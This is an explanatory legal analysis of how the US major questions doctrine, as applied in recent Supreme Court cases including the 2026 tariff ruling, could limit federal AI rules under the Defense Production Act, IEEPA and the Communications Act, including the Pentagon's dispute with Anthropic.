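# The major questions doctrine as a limit on US agency regulation of AI

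## How the major questions doctrine limits what agencies may do

The major questions doctrine is a rule that US courts use to interpret statutes. When a federal agency or the President claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance, courts require clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the usual formulation in a 2014 case about greenhouse-gas permits, writing, "We expect Congress to speak clearly" before an agency makes decisions of that significance. The doctrine's name did not appear in a Supreme Court opinion until Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), according to the law firm Hunton's *Special Analysis*.

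The doctrine matters because agencies have no lawmaking power of their own. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so every binding agency rule must rest on a statute. A company burdened by a rule can ask a court to set it aside by arguing that the statute does not authorize it.

This is a problem for AI regulation because Congress has passed no general law regulating frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, and officials have instead relied mostly on old statutes. The Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act of 1950 when it proposed in 2024 that AI developers report on their models. Officials have also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which dates from 1977. Neither law was written with AI training in mind, so whether a rule survives depends heavily on how broadly a court reads the statute's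 general words.

A challenger has three different arguments available here, and it is easy to run them together.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves which reading is best. A court can still agree with the agency, and Congress can still give the agency discretion, but the court decides how far that discretion extends.

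A nondelegation argument, unlike a major questions argument, challenges the statute itself. Congress may not hand its legislative power to another branch, and a statute that gives an agency no "intelligible principle" to follow is void no matter how clearly Congress wrote it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case about President Trump's tariffs, Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in dissent that the importers' nondelegation argument would have defeated the tariffs even if Congress had authorized tariffs by name.

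Under the major questions doctrine, courts read a statute narrowly rather than striking it down, so Congress can still give the agency the disputed power by passing a clearer law. Kavanaugh observed that the doctrine matters only when courts would ordinarily uphold the agency's reading. An agency with a weak reading would lose under *Loper Bright* anyway.

### The two-step test

The modern test comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had read its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as allowing it to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Secretary of Education had read a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules during an emergency as allowing him to cancel $430 billion of debt. The government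 lost both cases 6–3.

*West Virginia* is a purer example of the doctrine than *Biden v. Nebraska*, the student-loan case. Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine* points out that the majority in *Nebraska* found no authorization even with the ordinary tools of interpretation, and gave the doctrine as an additional reason.

A court applying the test asks whether the question is major and, if it is, whether Congress clearly authorized the agency to decide it. No opinion sets a threshold for "major". The justices look for signs:

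- Cost. The Court has counted an eviction moratorium worth nearly $50 billion, the EPA's plan with its billions in compliance costs, and the $430 billion of student debt.
- Political dispute. Student-loan cancellation was already the subject of a sharp national argument when the Secretary acted.
- Novelty. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had existed for half a century without adopting a broad public-health rule when it imposed a vaccine mandate on 84 million people.
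- An old or minor provision. The Court described the part of the Clean Air Act that the EPA used as a "previously little-used backwater".
- Congress's refusal to act. Suspicion grows when Congress has considered and repeatedly declined to pass a law granting the same power.
- A poor fit with the agency's job. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public-health agency, lost when it tried to regulate rental housing.

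An AI rule issued under a statute from 1950 or 1977 would already show two signs of a major question, an old law and a new use of it, and failed AI bills in Congress could be a third. AI rules are likely to differ most in cost. Sending a report to the government costs little, while waiting for a license before training a model could be very expensive.

Clear authorization is harder to define. In the key passage of *West Virginia*, reproduced in *Constitutional Law* (Barnett and Blackman, 2022), the Court called for "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" but did not specify how much more. The justices agree that Congress need not use particular words. In *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch accepted that "tariff", "duty" or "tax on imported goods" would have authorized tariffs, but he did not accept a verb as broad as "regulate", which could cover almost anything a government does.

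In the same case, Chief Justice John Roberts looked at how Congress had granted tariff power in other statutes. Those statutes mention duties and set limits such as a cap of 15% or 50%, a term of 150 days, a prior investigation, or public hearings. He therefore found it improbable that Congress had granted an unlimited tariff power in general words.

A statute written in general terms can sometimes be enough. In *Biden v. Missouri*, decided the same day in January 2022 that OSHA lost its vaccine case, the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers. The statute didn't mention vaccines; it gave the Department of Health and Human Services a general power to impose safety requirements on healthcare facilities. But the federal government regularly required healthcare workers to take safety precautions, and the new requirement resembled what the department already did.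 Regulators who want to apply a general statute to AI would presumably cite this case.

The two steps overlap, so the same fact can count against an agency twice. Roberts treated novelty and scale as reasons to require clear authorization. Kavanaugh, in his dissent, used novelty, past interpretations, the fit with the official's expertise and the obscurity of the language to decide whether the authorization was clear.

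### What kind of rule it is

The justices who accept the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule, which deliberately tilts interpretation to protect a constitutional value, here Congress's control of lawmaking. Part of his argument in *Learning Resources* is that if a court mistakenly reads a power into a statute, Congress can take the power back only by passing a new law, which the President who now holds that power can veto.

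He also argues that the rule is old. In 1786 an English court held that the Company of Cutlers could not seize a member's badly made forks under its general power to regulate the trade, because Parliament had not expressly granted a power of forfeiture. American courts read the powers of railroad commissions in a similar way a century later. On this view, the decades of Chevron deference were a departure from the older rule.

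Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave a milder account in her concurrence in *Nebraska*, arguing that judges should read statutes in context, as people read everyday instructions. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thinks most people would say that the babysitter had exceeded her instructions, even though the trip was fun, unless there were some further clue, such as park tickets left on the counter. The context of a statute, she argues, includes a Constitution that gives lawmaking to Congress, so a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself.

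In the tariff case, Gorsuch replied to Barrett that ordinary reading cannot explain the precedents. For example, nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug, but the Court held in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco products. He thought the babysitter example works only because people already assume that an agent needs express permission to do something extraordinary. Barrett answered that she had never held the position he was attacking, since she relies on context and constitutional structure as well as common sense. She also asked where judges would get the authority to prefer an "inferior-but-tenable" reading to the best one.

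Gorsuch probably describes the older cases better, because the tobacco decision is hard to explain any other way. Barrett's question about authority is still a good one, and Gorsuch answers it mainly by pointing to other clear-statement rules that the Court already applies. Their disagreement would matter if an agency had the best reading of a broad statute but could not point to specific words. Gorsuch would probably rule against the agency, but Barrett might not, because she accepts that "less obvious" clues can be enough.

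Scholars' more basic complaint is that the doctrine has no limits, so judges can choose when to use it. *West Virginia v. EPA*, a Cato Institute commentary, faults Roberts for deciding that the case was major before analyzing the statute in much depth, and for giving lower courts little guidance. Shugerman (2023) objects that Roberts did not explain the doctrine's interpretive basis in *Nebraska* either, and finds Barrett's attempt to supply one so unconvincing that it counts against her.

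Lazarus (2024) adds an objection about environmental law that also applies to any fast-moving technology. Congress often chooses broad words on purpose because it knows it cannot foresee what will need regulating, but the Court now tells it that those words were not enough and that it must legislate again. Gorsuch's reply to this sort of argument is that officials have strong incentives to exploit loose language, and that a rule sending large decisions back to Congress works in Congress's favor. That is fair in principle, but it does little to help a Congress that tried to plan ahead and now has to find the votes a second time.

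The main defence against the charge that the doctrine is vague is that courts need time to clarify it. In *Biden v. Nebraska and the Continued Refinement of the Major Questions Doctrine*, Capozzi treats the tests for what counts as a major question and as clear authority as still developing, and sees the student-loan case as a step in working them out. Most legal standards do start out loose and become more definite as courts decide cases. The tariff ruling gives some evidence on whether this one has.

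### The tariff ruling of February 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump used it in 2025 to impose duties on Canadian, Mexican and Chinese goods, and then a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The effective rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

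All six justices in the majority agreed that the text of IEEPA does not let the President impose duties. Many federal statutes let officials "regulate" something, and the government could not name one in which that word includes a power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things the President may do to foreign transactions, and imposing duties is not among them. Reading "regulate" to include taxes would also make the statute partly unconstitutional, because the same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing.

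Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century. To show the stakes, he cited the government's own claims of a $4 trillion cut in the deficit and trade agreements worth up to $15 trillion. He wrote that the doctrine applied with particular force because taxation is a core power of Congress.

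Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the major questions doctrine. She combined IEEPA's nine verbs with its eleven kinds of transaction to get 99 powers, and observed that none of them, apart from the one in dispute, raises revenue. Gorsuch suggested that she was applying the doctrine without naming it. Kagan replied that she had not adopted it. Jackson wrote separately that the committee reports on the statute settled the question.

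Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He accepted that the tariffs were major but argued that Congress had clearly authorized them. He cited President Nixon's 10% tariff of 1971, which Nixon's lawyers had defended under the same words in an earlier statute. An appeals court had upheld that tariff two years before Congress reused those words in IEEPA.

The exchange between Gorsuch and Kavanaugh bears on the scholars' complaint. Both worked through the same four clues: novelty, past interpretations, the official's expertise and the clarity of the language. Kavanaugh found that all four favored the President, while Gorsuch found that three weighed against him. If two of the doctrine's strongest supporters can disagree that much on one record, the clues leave judges a lot of discretion. The simple partisan version of the criticism is weaker, because three Republican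 appointees used the doctrine against a Republican President when it had recently stopped two large programs of a Democratic one.

The government had also asked for exceptions for emergencies and for foreign affairs, and the groups split differently on each.

Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused to make an exception to the doctrine for emergencies. Roberts added that the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in *Nebraska*, where he wrote for six justices. Kagan and the justices who joined her did not reach the question because they never applied the doctrine, but they would not let a declared emergency make up for missing statutory language. The dissenters used the emergency setting to explain why Congress had written so broadly, but did not propose a separate emergency exception.

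Kavanaugh's group would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. They reasoned that Congress normally means to give the President wide discretion in foreign policy and national security, so courts should read those statutes as written. Roberts's group rejected that exception for tariffs because the peacetime tariff power belongs to Congress alone, and did not decide whether the exception covers other powers. Gorsuch went slightly further toward the government's position, accepting that the doctrine may have less force where the President has overlapping constitutional authority. Kagan's group again took no position because it did not need the doctrine in either setting.

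Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), a law firm's analysis published the same day, describes the rejection of an emergency exception as a "holding" that future challengers can use in other cases, and says foreign affairs is no "safe harbor". This is too strong, because the sections that only three justices supported are not binding precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. Challengers can still cite *Nebraska* on emergencies, but they have nothing comparable to cite on foreign affairs.

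A challenger to an AI rule therefore faces quite different votes in the two settings. In a purely domestic case, Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito all accept the doctrine. Kavanaugh said in his dissent that he remains "a strong proponent" of it. A challenger needs five of these six votes and can win without Barrett, who is the most likely to side with the agency if its reading of the statute is the most natural one. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would vote for a challenger only on the ordinary meaning of the text, though the tariff case shows that they will rule against the executive branch on that basis.

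At most three justices would apply the doctrine in a foreign-affairs case, and they would do so reliably only where the power in question belongs to Congress alone. Kavanaugh himself counted six justices who would not apply it in such a case. A challenger would have to win on the statute's text, with votes from both Roberts's group and Kagan's.

Much may therefore depend on which kind of case an AI rule presents, and the justices have not agreed on how to decide. Gorsuch would ask whether the President has independent constitutional power over the subject. Kavanaugh would ask whether the statute concerns foreign affairs or national security, which could exempt many more rules. Gorsuch objected that Kavanaugh's test has no obvious limit, since climate change and the pandemic were also global problems and the Court applied the doctrine to both. AI could be described as a global problem too.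 A rule about foreign customers of American cloud companies is fairly easy to classify as a foreign matter, but a reporting duty for American developers is harder to classify if the government defends it as a matter of national defense.

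## Reporting rules for AI developers under the Defense Production Act

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule to carry out President Biden's October 2023 AI order (Executive Order 14110). The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers training an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations. It also covers building or acquiring a computing cluster that is networked at more than 300 gigabits per second and can in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days at that speed to reach 10^26 operations. BIS noted that virtually no model then in use had passed the training threshold.

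Anyone in the United States who did either of these things, or planned to within six months, would have to email BIS every quarter. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. The questions would have to cover training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to find a model's dangerous behavior. BIS could also ask about anything else related to safety, reliability or national security. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep confirming this for seven more quarters.

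BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about two months of one employee's time at each. The rule did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### Section 705 and the national defense

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" from any person. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," for enforcing or administering the Act. Congress added that this power "includes" gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense.

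These words expressly cover requiring reports, which is what BIS wanted to do. But the reports must help administer the DPA, which is about supplying the national defense, so the legal argument is mostly about how far "national defense" extends.

The Act defines "national defense" broadly, including military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, reports that the original 1950 definition covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

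BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will soon need the most advanced models. It concluded that the government needs to know how many companies are developing such models and whether it should stimulate more development. The government also needs to know, on this argument, whether the models are reliable enough for military use and secure against cyberattack, and whether adversaries could use them to make weapons.

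The supply argument is the strongest, since industrial surveys normally count producers and look for shortages. Questions about whether a model can replicate itself, or help an amateur make a biological weapon, are further from production. BIS said the answers would show whether the defense industry needed investment in safer systems or in countermeasures. That connection is reasonable, but a judge who wanted to narrow the rule would probably start with these questions.

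### The critics and Bullock's reply

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the DPA is an emergency power and AI is not an emergency, that the reporting duty would be "ongoing and indefinite", and that the government "lacks clear authority" in this area.

Mehra makes a more developed case. She concedes that section 705, read alone, would give the President wide discretion, but argues that the section limits this discretion by tying it to the administration of the Act. Past presidents mostly used the DPA when the country was short of something tangible, such as minerals, ventilators or vaccines. AI is not in short supply, and she thinks the reports were really meant to inform future regulation. She also relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between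 an executive order and the purposes of the procurement statute it relied on.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gave the fullest defense of the rule in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). He replies to critics that nothing in the DPA forbids continuous surveys or confines the Act to boosting defense production. Presidents of both parties have used it for other purposes for decades, including to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to block Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. He thinks critics can reasonably call the rule bad policy but have a much harder time showing that it is illegal.

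Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, complains that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" has let administrations of both parties subsidize favored industries. This complaint has a weakness as a legal argument. The major questions doctrine protects Congress's choices, and Congress itself did much of the expanding by widening the definition several times.

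Bullock's reading of the text is more convincing. Mehra also argues mainly against the executive order, and relies a good deal on the order's concern with bias, fraud and lost jobs, which BIS did not use to justify its rule. And Mehra accepts that the President could use the DPA to make developers evaluate and train their models to counter attacks on defense networks, which would demand more of them than a report does.

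The critics' historical argument is stronger. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls the public arguments against the order "legally dubious", but accepts that indefinite reporting in peacetime was unusual. Earlier surveys under section 705, including a BIS survey of the AI industry in 1994, covered an industry at a single point in time. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data would intrude on business owners and workers.

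### Would the rule have been a major question?

Bullock's post does not discuss the major questions doctrine, and Mehra raises it only briefly, in relation to the executive order. No court has ruled on the order's reporting duty or the BIS rule. Any application of the two-step test to the rule is therefore an inference from the Supreme Court's cases.

The government's best argument is that the rule would cost companies relatively little. Even if each of the 5,000 hours cost $500, the total would be $2.5 million a year, while the eviction moratorium that the Court struck down had an economic impact of nearly $50 billion. Mehra argues that companies would need specialist staff and might have to delay products. Some of this is plausible, because BIS's questions could go well beyond the "e-mail or two" that Bullock describes. But the rule did not require BIS's approval for a launch, so delays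 seem unlikely to cost billions.

A challenger would have a stronger argument about the breadth of the power than about the cost of compliance. If section 705 supports permanent reporting by AI developers, it presumably supports the same for any industry with some link to infrastructure or homeland security, and the Court does consider the breadth of the authority that an agency claims. But this would be a broad power to collect information, whereas the agencies that lost in the Supreme Court had claimed powers to change how people live or do business.

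The novelty of the reporting duty helps a challenger only slightly. BIS had regularly required companies to answer surveys, and the new element was the lack of an end date. The duty looks more like the healthcare vaccine requirement upheld in *Biden v. Missouri* than like a public-health agency's regulation of rents. The statute's age also helps a challenger little. Section 705 dates from 1950, but BIS uses it often and Congress has renewed the Act many times.

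The evidence of political dispute is mixed. Republican officials attacked the order's use of the DPA, and Mehra counts 694 AI bills in 45 state legislatures in 2024. But a month after BIS proposed the rule, Bullock complained that hardly anyone had noticed it. Mehra also notes that Congress had considered more than 120 AI bills and passed only a handful. This would be stronger evidence if Congress had repeatedly rejected a reporting duty in particular.

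BIS is a reasonable choice for part of the job because it runs industrial surveys and so has experience judging what the defense industry can supply. Its expertise in assessing whether a model could escape human control is less obvious.

Together, these signs probably do not make the rule a major question. If a court disagreed, the government would still have a good chance of showing clear authorization. In the tariff case, the government had to find a power to tax in the word "regulate", but section 705 explicitly mentions reports. The word "includes" also suggests that industry studies are only one example of what the power covers. A challenger would have to argue that Congress clearly authorized reports about defense production but not reports about the safety of commercial AI. That argument could succeed against some of BIS's questions but seems unlikely to defeat the whole rule.

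### Who could have sued, and what became of the rule

A federal court will hear a challenge only from someone whom the rule injures. Bullock therefore thought that a lab that had to report would probably have to bring the suit itself, since an advocacy group could not sue on its behalf. None of the leading labs had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time to answer, and handle the information securely. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers.

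This was not surprising, since the leading labs had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. But the protection it gave the rule was fragile, because any one company that had to report could have changed its mind and sued, as could a new company that crossed the threshold.

Bullock expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration dropped it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule, and the proposal does not appear to have gone further. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later administration could propose a similar rule, which would raise the same untested legal questions.

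### Title I and the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Title I of the DPA is much more coercive than section 705, because it lets the President tell companies what to do as well as what to disclose. On February 24, 2026, four days after the tariff ruling, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

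Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the strength of the government's position depended on what it demanded. Title I allows the President to give defense contracts priority over a company's other work. He may also require a company to accept a contract, and may allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for the national defense.

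The mildest demand would be priority access, meaning the Pentagon would get the same Claude as other customers, but ahead of them. Congress wrote this power into the Act in plain terms, and agencies use it regularly, including for software, so a company would have almost no argument against it under the major questions doctrine. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was not about priority access.

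A demand for Claude without the contractual limits is harder to judge. The government could argue that the model would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change, and that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" covers this. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, which helps Anthropic, but they also let the department direct otherwise, which helps the government. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government, though he cites Bullock's observation that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

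The doctrine gives Anthropic a real argument here, because the government would be relying on general words about conditions instead of a specific power. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. A court could see a large new use of a rarely used power, much as the Supreme Court did when the EPA relied on a neglected part of the Clean Air Act.

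Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove safety restrictions from the model itself would go further. A retrained model looks like a new product. Some agencies believe that the DPA lets them order products that a company does not normally make, but Baker objects that if Congress meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". His objection closely resembles the major questions test. The government's best textual reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and that retraining is development. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this. He compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, though he notes that the FBI relied on a weaker statute. Retraining could also raise a free-speech claim if a developer's choices about training count as editorial judgment.

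The statutory text is less specific and precedents are fewer the further a government demand goes beyond access to an existing product. The reporting duty Biden imposed on AI developers makes it harder to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but it does not show that the Act allows compelled retraining.

Whether the justices would apply the doctrine here is less certain than Rozenshtein suggests. Justice Kavanaugh would exempt national security, and an order about military AI is close to the center of that exemption. Justice Gorsuch's test depends on the President's own constitutional powers, and the Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. That suggests a President has little such power over a domestic company's products. Anthropic might then have needed votes from Justice Kagan's group,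 based on the ordinary meaning of the text, as the importers did in the tariff case.

No court had to decide, because the government instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein points out that this fit poorly with the earlier threat, since the DPA would apply only if the Pentagon needed Anthropic's technology. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and that Anthropic was considering further review.

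### Whether mobilizing industry is a major question

The same doubts could affect the DPA's original purpose. Ward (2025), in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, imagines a crisis with China in 2027 in which the President orders defense contractors to build new weapons ahead of older systems and foreign orders. The contractors sue, delaying mobilization while the courts decide. Ward, a Pentagon official who works on the industrial base, argues that the sums would easily exceed those the Court has called major, and that Congress wrote the DPA in the broad language that the Court now distrusts. The Act also has almost no case law, partly because companies cooperated voluntarily in much of its best-known recent use, the COVID-19 vaccine program.

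Ward is probably too pessimistic about who would win. Congress wrote Title I to put weapons orders first, so its authorization is about as clear as it could be, and Kavanaugh's group would be reluctant to apply the doctrine at all. But Ward's main concern is delay. A company with billions of dollars at stake may sue even if it expects to lose, and the lawsuit could delay the government by months it cannot spare. He recommends that the Pentagon tell Congress exactly what it plans to do under the Act, so Congress can rewrite any language that is too vague.

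The DPA was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Congress has so far extended it only briefly. In early September, President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended several expiring programs, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry to December 11, 2026. The administration was still using the Act in October, when it announced plans to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

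A longer renewal of the Act could narrow the President's powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that a House committee approved in April, would delete "or appropriate" from the main Title I power, so the President would have to find that an order is necessary. It would also let him control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only in a declared emergency, and normally for no more than a year. Neither change would settle whether the government can order a company to make something it does not already sell.

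## AI rules under emergency, communications and consumer protection law

Executive Order 14110 relied on a second old statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), for its rules about foreign customers. IEEPA is also the statute at issue in the tariff case. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used it to propose that American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers might be training powerful AI models.

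### The cloud-customer rule

According to LawAI, each provider would have to set up a "Customer Identification Program" to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them, and ensure that foreign resellers of its services did the same. The provider would also have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in an advanced AI model suited to "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The aim was to close a gap in export controls, since a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips may still be able to rent them.

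Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule, and President Trump later revoked the order behind it. But presidents of both parties have supported the idea. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, Trump himself ordered Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

After the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, IEEPA lets him "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" a range of transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A separate clause, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(2), lets him require any person to keep "a full record" of such transactions and to provide complete information about them, "in the form of reports or otherwise".

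These words fit a reporting duty much better than "regulate" fitted tariffs. The government could defend a requirement to report foreign training runs by citing "investigate" and a clause that expressly mentions records and reports. The rule would also concern foreign customers, and at most three justices seem willing to apply the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs. LawAI notes that this part of Biden's order caused much less controversy than the reporting duty for American developers.

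The identity checks have slightly weaker support in the statute's text. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too, and running a verification program goes beyond keeping records. The government would have to rely on the word "regulate", or on the end of the reporting clause, which covers information needed to enforce the President's other IEEPA powers. A court would probably accept this, because a duty to report on foreign customers would achieve little if the provider did not know who they were.

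IEEPA also limits the President to dealing with the threat he has declared. The cloud rule relied on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. That emergency covers reports about models that could help hackers, but reports about models that could help someone design a pathogen would probably need a new declaration.

IEEPA also has an exception that bars the President from using it to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" personal communications or the import and export of "informational materials". LawAI considers it unclear whether sending model weights abroad falls under this exception. Weights are a file of numbers, so they resemble information, but people use them to run a machine and cannot read them like a book. A ban could easily conflict with the exception. The reporting duty is less vulnerable, because the exception does not mention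 investigating. In 2020 two federal courts blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok under IEEPA, partly because the app carries informational materials.

### From reports to licenses

LawAI suggests that the President could use IEEPA to create a partial licensing system by attaching safety conditions to foreign transactions. A foreign company might have to meet security standards before selling an AI model in the United States, or an American lab might have to undergo a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The statute mentions licenses, and the Treasury has long used them to permit exceptions to sanctions. A license for foreign sales would therefore have some support in the text, unless the exception for information barred it.

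IEEPA would not authorize the President to require a license for an American company to train a model at home and sell it to Americans. The statute covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and a purely domestic sale involves none. The government could answer that nearly every large AI developer has some foreign investors or users, and that "any interest" includes even these connections. But that reading would let the President control an American industry because of a small foreign connection, and no President has used IEEPA that way. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett would have good reason to apply the major questions doctrine, and Justice Kagan and the justices who joined her could reject the government's argument on the ordinary meaning of the text.

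Some scholars feared that the doctrine would weaken IEEPA much more broadly. *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, a Michigan Law Review article published before the tariff ruling, argues that it endangers economic sanctions in general. Sanctions rely on broad statutory language, and their effects can be as large as those of the programs the Court has struck down. The United States imported about $13 billion of Russian oil and gasoline in 2021, and the 2022 ban on those imports contributed to record gasoline prices. Trump's 2020 order against TikTok affected an app with more than 100 million monthly American users.

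The tariff ruling makes this fear look exaggerated, because every justice in the majority relied on the absence of a taxing power from IEEPA's list. A ban on Russian oil rests on "prohibit", which is in the list. The Court drew a similar line in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), holding that IEEPA let the President cancel creditors' court-ordered holds on frozen Iranian assets and transfer the assets, but not suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. It upheld the suspension anyway, because other legislation suggested that Congress had consented. A court that required clear authorization today might be less willing to infer consent this way.

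The article's other argument, which has held up better, is that an exception for foreign affairs would tempt presidents to pursue domestic policy through foreign-affairs statutes and leave judges to police a boundary that nobody can draw neatly. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh have since disagreed about exactly where that boundary lies. A president who wanted to license American AI developers but could not get a law through Congress would have an obvious reason to describe them as a foreign-affairs problem.

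### The December 2025 order and the FCC

The Trump administration has mostly looked to old statutes for a different purpose, which is to get rid of state AI laws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the main tasks to four parts of the government:

- The Attorney General must form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
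- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and deny states on the list part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, must explain when its own statute overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

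The President cannot cancel a state law alone, so each of these steps needs support from the Constitution or a statute. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) analyzed a leaked draft with the same main elements. He thought the threat to broadband money was the most likely to influence states, with more than $21 billion potentially at stake. A state could sue, arguing that Congress never authorized Commerce to use broadband grants to influence AI policy. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island accepted a similar argument about immigration conditions on transportation grants. But a poorer state might drop an AI bill to avoid years of delay, even if it expected to win in court.

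The FCC's part raises the major questions doctrine most directly. Bullock presumes that the disclosure standard would target laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to be open about safety. An agency can usually override state rules only in areas Congress has empowered it to regulate. The Communications Act of 1934 gives the FCC power over "telecommunications services" and some power over "information services", and Bullock argues that AI systems fall into neither category under existing precedents. He also notes that the FCC had never before claimed significant authority over AI development.

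Supporters of preemption have reached the same conclusion. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly favors overriding state AI laws but calls the attempt to do it through the Communications Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility" in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* (2025). Spiwak's view deserves extra weight because he supports the policy that he says the law does not permit. Harold Feld largely agrees with him in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, written for the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Feld argues that the FCC's case is especially weak while broadband counts as an information service, a category over which the agency has limited power.

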